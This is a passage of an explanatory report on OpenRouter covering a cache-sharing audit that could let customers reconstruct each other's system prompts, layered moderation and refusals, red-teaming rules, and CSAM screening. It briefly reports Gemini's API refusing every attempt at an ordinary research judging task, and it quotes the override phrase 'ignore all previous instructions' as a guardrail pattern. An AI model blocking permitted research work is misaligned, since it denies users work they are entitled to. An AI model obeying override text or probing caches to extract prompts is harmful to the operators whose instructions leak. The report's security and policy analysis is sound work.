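The audit tested whether caches were shared and did not recover any real customer's prompt. The most likely targets are the instructions that an application sends with every request, because they stay in the cache and competitors may be able to guess parts of them. Fahey warns that an attacker could reconstruct such instructions or learn that a company uses a particular workflow. A one-off personal message is harder to guess and soon drops out of the cache. Many short prompts never enter it. OpenAI, for example, caches nothing under 1,024 tokens on its newer models.

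### Disclosure and possible fixes

Fahey reported the findings to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was then private. Fahey sent an invitation and got no response.

OpenRouter appears not to have published a reply or announced a fix since then. In its caching documentation of December 1, 2026, OpenRouter explains how it sends a customer's later requests to the same provider to save money, but does not discuss isolation between customers. It sends one provider, Z.AI, a key derived from the customer's account. OpenRouter says this is to reuse the cache more often, though the key might also isolate customers from one another. OpenRouter could have fixed the problem without announcing it, and only a new audit would show whether it has.

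Preventing customers from probing each other's caches is now easier, at least for OpenAI's models. Fahey recommended that providers let a gateway label each request with the customer it came from, and keep a separate cache for each label. At the time, OpenAI's cache key only influenced which machine handled a request. OpenAI says that on GPT-5.6 and later models, separate keys keep customers' cache use apart and help prevent one customer from probing another's cache. OpenRouter accepts this key from customers and uses it to choose a provider, but does not say whether it passes the key on to OpenAI or adds one of its own.

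Zero data retention (ZDR) restricts what providers store, but it does not guarantee isolation between users, which a provider can offer with or without ZDR. For example, a provider could delete everything within five minutes and still let one customer detect another's prompt during that time. OpenRouter selects ZDR endpoints by what they store and permits implicit caching, so customers who turn ZDR on may still share a cache.

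BYOK prevented sharing in Fahey's tests, but by default OpenRouter falls back to its shared accounts if a customer's key hits a rate limit or fails. Customers who need isolation can prevent this by choosing the strictest fallback setting, "Never use any other provider or key for this key's models", though some requests will then fail. The milder setting, which rules out shared capacity on one provider, still allows other providers to answer through OpenRouter's accounts. BYOK costs 5% of the model's normal price on OpenRouter, after a monthly allowance of $25,000 in usage for pay-as-you-go customers.

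Even then, a company that serves many customers through its own key is in the same position as OpenRouter. The provider treats those customers as one organization, so the company has to keep their caches separate itself.

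## Who screens prompts and responses

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what companies store after they answer a request, but their software can still check the request while processing it. *Red Teaming*, a page in OpenRouter's developer documentation, warns that some safety classifiers read prompts in memory and can flag them even with full ZDR. OpenRouter, the provider and the model can each stop a request, and the result for the customer depends on which one does.

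### Five kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who applies it | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | OpenRouter, on the customer's instructions | Error 403, with the reason for the block |
| Universal screening | OpenRouter, on all traffic | Not stated; OpenRouter may keep and report the content |
| Provider-required moderation | OpenRouter, on the provider's instructions | Error 403, with an excerpt of the flagged text |
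| Provider's filter | The provider | An error from the provider, or a response that breaks off |
| Refusal | The model, as its developer trained it | An ordinary response that declines the request |

Suppose a novelist asks for a violent murder scene in a writing app that runs on OpenRouter. The app's owner has set a guardrail against prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. The request contains none, so it passes. It also contains no child sexual abuse material, so it passes OpenRouter's universal screening. If the provider requires moderation, OpenRouter checks the prompt for other forbidden content and stops the request if the check flags the violence. Otherwise the provider receives the prompt and may reject it with its own filter. If the filter lets it through, the model may still decline to write the scene.

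A refusal registers as a success in the app's software because the model has returned text. It also costs money, because it is neither an error nor an empty response, which OpenRouter does not charge for under its enterprise agreement.

Guardrails give customers the most control. According to OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026), the company added a prompt-injection guardrail on May 8 that can flag, redact or block text. It checks for fixed wording patterns, such as "ignore all previous instructions", so it could also block a harmless request to summarize an article about prompt injection.

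Providers' filters make similar mistakes. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how heavily other responses had been censored, but Gemini's API blocked every attempt on stated safety grounds.

### Moderation that a provider requires

A provider can ask OpenRouter to screen prompts for it. As of 2025, OpenRouter's machine-readable model list marked models subject to this screening with a true-or-false field, `is_moderated`. The field described the model's top provider, so another provider of the same model could have a different rule.

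OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*, in a copy from June 2026, describes what happens when the check flags a prompt. The customer gets error 403 ("Forbidden") with four pieces of information:

- `reasons`: why the check flagged the prompt.
- `flagged_input`: the flagged passage, up to 100 characters. OpenRouter cuts the middle out of longer passages.
- `provider_name`: the provider that asked for moderation.
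- `model_slug`: the model.

OpenRouter returns a 403 error when moderation stops a request, but also for guardrail blocks and missing permissions. Developers can tell these cases apart by the error details. A moderation error includes the reasons and the flagged passage, while a prompt-injection block lists the patterns that matched. If the provider returns an error, OpenRouter passes on the provider's name and the original error.

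Once a response has started to stream, the status code stays at 200 ("OK"), and OpenRouter reports any later error inside the stream. An app that checks only the status code could mistake a response that a provider's filter cut off for a complete one.

The flagged passage also creates a small privacy risk. A company might require ZDR and leave private logging off but still save error messages in its own systems for debugging. Those messages would contain excerpts from some of its users' most sensitive prompts.

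### The "self-moderated" Claude listings

OpenRouter used to offer some of Anthropic's Claude models in two versions, one that it moderated and one that it did not. In an October 2024 copy of its listing for "Claude v2.0 (self-moderated)", OpenRouter said that moderation happened "on the provider's side instead of OpenRouter's". It described this version as faster, and as identical to the standard one for requests that passed moderation. The speed presumably came from skipping OpenRouter's check.

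The documentation later became vaguer. In a November 2025 copy of *Self-Moderated Variant*, OpenRouter told customers to add `:beta` to any model's name to let the model apply its own filtering and safety guidelines. This wording blurs the difference between a provider's filter and a model's trained refusals. A provider can adjust a filter without changing the model, while changing what a model refuses usually takes more training. The page's example was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model built to classify content as safe or unsafe, which is a poor illustration of how the Claude listings worked.

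OpenRouter still documented the moderation error in June 2026, so it probably still moderates some models. The documentation does not name them, and the 2024 Claude listings are too old to rely on, so customers have to check each model's current entry.

### User identifiers and suspensions

A provider that detects abuse from one of OpenRouter's shared accounts may not know which customer is responsible, but it can still ask OpenRouter to act. Under section 5.5 of its August 31 terms, OpenRouter may suspend a customer's access to a model at the provider's request, and it does not promise advance notice. The customer must then resolve the matter with the provider, even though the provider may have no record of them.

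Someone has to connect the offending request to a customer, but OpenRouter could do this without sending providers an identifier. It keeps metadata on every request and could match a complaint to an account by time and model. On May 28, 2025, it announced support for end-user IDs, which let an app label each request with the person who made it, but this does not establish that providers receive the labels. In section 6.8 of its terms, OpenRouter says only that it tries to tell models which country a request came from.

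At least one provider, Z.AI, receives a key linked to the account, but for caching rather than abuse tracking. Apps should therefore use random end-user IDs instead of names or email addresses.

OpenRouter requires safety researchers to get written approval before "red teaming", which it defines as prompt injection, jailbreaking or any other adversarial action meant to compromise a model or violate its terms. It often decides on approval requests within five business days. Testing without approval can lead to a ban by the provider or from OpenRouter entirely. The definition has no exception for companies that test their own products, so a company that wants to attack its own chatbot through OpenRouter should get approval first.

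### Do hosts of open-weight models restrict less?

What a company's policies forbid can differ from what its software blocks. Companies that host open-weight models have a reputation for restricting less than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but that reputation is based on confusing the two.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found that model developers had adopted broad bans on dangerous uses in their terms of service or model licences. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to follow its Usage Policy. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* holds developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

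Rules for open-weight models vary more. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable-use policy, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. Companies that host these models can add their own rules. For every model, OpenRouter's terms also require customers to obey the law and the terms of the model and its provider.

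OpenAI also enforces its rules actively. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes comparing content with known abuse images, running classifiers, having people review what these flag, and banning offenders. Nothing technical forces a provider hosting open-weight models to do any of this. If it does none of it, only the model's training and OpenRouter's own checks restrain what the model produces.

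But some hosts do filter. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure by default screened prompts and responses for many of the open-weight models it hosted, including Llama models. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports an older case, in which OctoML, which ran image models for the website Civitai, added a filter against sexually explicit images to everything Civitai's users generated, and the users had no say in it.

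The reputation is therefore partly fair, since anyone can run an open-weight model without a filter. But it does not predict how a particular endpoint behaves, because two providers on OpenRouter can serve the same model with different filters. A customer who needs to know has to read the provider's terms and test ordinary examples of the intended use.

### Roleplay on open-weight models

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed in 2025, more than any other category. They suggested that looser content filters were part of these models' appeal.

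The 52% figure does not show that filters explain the pattern, because the researchers measured topics and did not compare filters between endpoints. Price could explain it just as well, since long fictional conversations use many tokens and open-weight models are often cheap. Developers have also adapted many open-weight models for fiction. The figure also describes what people do with open-weight models, not which models roleplayers choose. A researcher could test the filter explanation by comparing how much roleplay the same open-weight model attracts at a strict host and at a lenient one with similar prices and speeds.

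### Does the route to a model matter?

OpenRouter accesses models through providers' APIs, so its users may face different restrictions from people who use ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser. Lipphardt and colleagues looked for this difference but did not test OpenRouter. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once through the web and once through the API. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group that included violence and drugs. Two of the researchers and two language models then judged which response in each pair was more heavily moderated.

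| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

GPT-4o's figures, 18% on the web against 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT by API, are the shares of pairs in which one response was more restrictive than the other. In most pairs, GPT-4o judged both responses equally moderated. In their abstract, the researchers incorrectly present the figures as the share of responses that were moderated.

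All three judges' results point in the same direction, but they are weak evidence that either route is stricter. If neither were, a gap at least as large as the one GPT-4o found would appear by chance about 12% of the time for Gemini and 47% of the time for ChatGPT. The researchers' own judgments provide even weaker evidence. Only Claude Haiku found a gap too large to attribute to chance, and it agreed with the researchers on only 45% of the Gemini pairs and 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

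A separate classifier, which rated each response on its own, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web responses as moderated, compared with 26% of its API responses. For Gemini, the figures were 78% on the web and 89% through the API.

The study also collected only one response per statement from each route, so some of the gaps may be random variation in the models' answers. The researchers could not see whether a filter, a hidden instruction or something else caused the differences. Web apps may well be stricter because they serve the general public, but the study does not establish by how much, and it provides no estimate for OpenRouter.

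### Screening for child sexual abuse material

OpenRouter added rules on scanning uploaded files for CSAM and malware in its terms of August 31, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The terms let OpenRouter scan a file before, during or after sending it to the provider, so the scan may come too late to stop the request.

By December 5, the policy covered ordinary requests too. On its privacy page, OpenRouter says it "will screen inference requests, including ZDR traffic" for CSAM in transit. It may keep flagged content for human review, reporting, and legally required preservation. The page uses the future tense and gives no start date, so it is unclear whether the screening had begun.

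The scope is also uncertain. OpenRouter's terms refer to "known" CSAM, which is normally detected by comparing an image's digital fingerprint with a database of images that investigators have already identified. Its privacy page refers instead to "potential" CSAM, which could include new images flagged by a classifier, or even text. OpenRouter also mentions only requests, so it may not screen the images that models generate.

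US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it and, since 2024, to preserve the reported content for a year. The law does not require them to search for such material, so OpenRouter's screening is voluntary.

The case for screening everyone is strong. OpenRouter sends traffic to dozens of providers, and without a common check, protection would depend on which provider received the request. An early check matters more under zero data retention (ZDR), because the provider deletes the content and cannot examine it later. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most of the world and that their circulation harms the victims again. Screening also benefits OpenRouter's other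 customers, since a provider could respond to abuse by restricting the account they all share.

The privacy objection is that customers who chose ZDR cannot opt out, and that a mistaken flag could expose a private image to a reviewer. Such mistakes matter more for classifiers than for fingerprint matching, because CSAM is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose 1 in 100,000 images is CSAM, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million images, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right.

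These numbers are invented, and real ones have been hard to find. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified CSAM. That began to change on November 16, 2026, when OpenAI released an image classifier to vetted organizations, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Alongside the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card covering its precision and known limitations.

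OpenRouter does not name its screening tools or give their error rates on its privacy page. Matching known images is easy to justify without error rates, because it reveals almost nothing about other content and rarely makes mistakes. If OpenRouter also uses a classifier, customers need to know how often it is wrong, who reviews the flagged content, and how soon OpenRouter deletes any that proves harmless.
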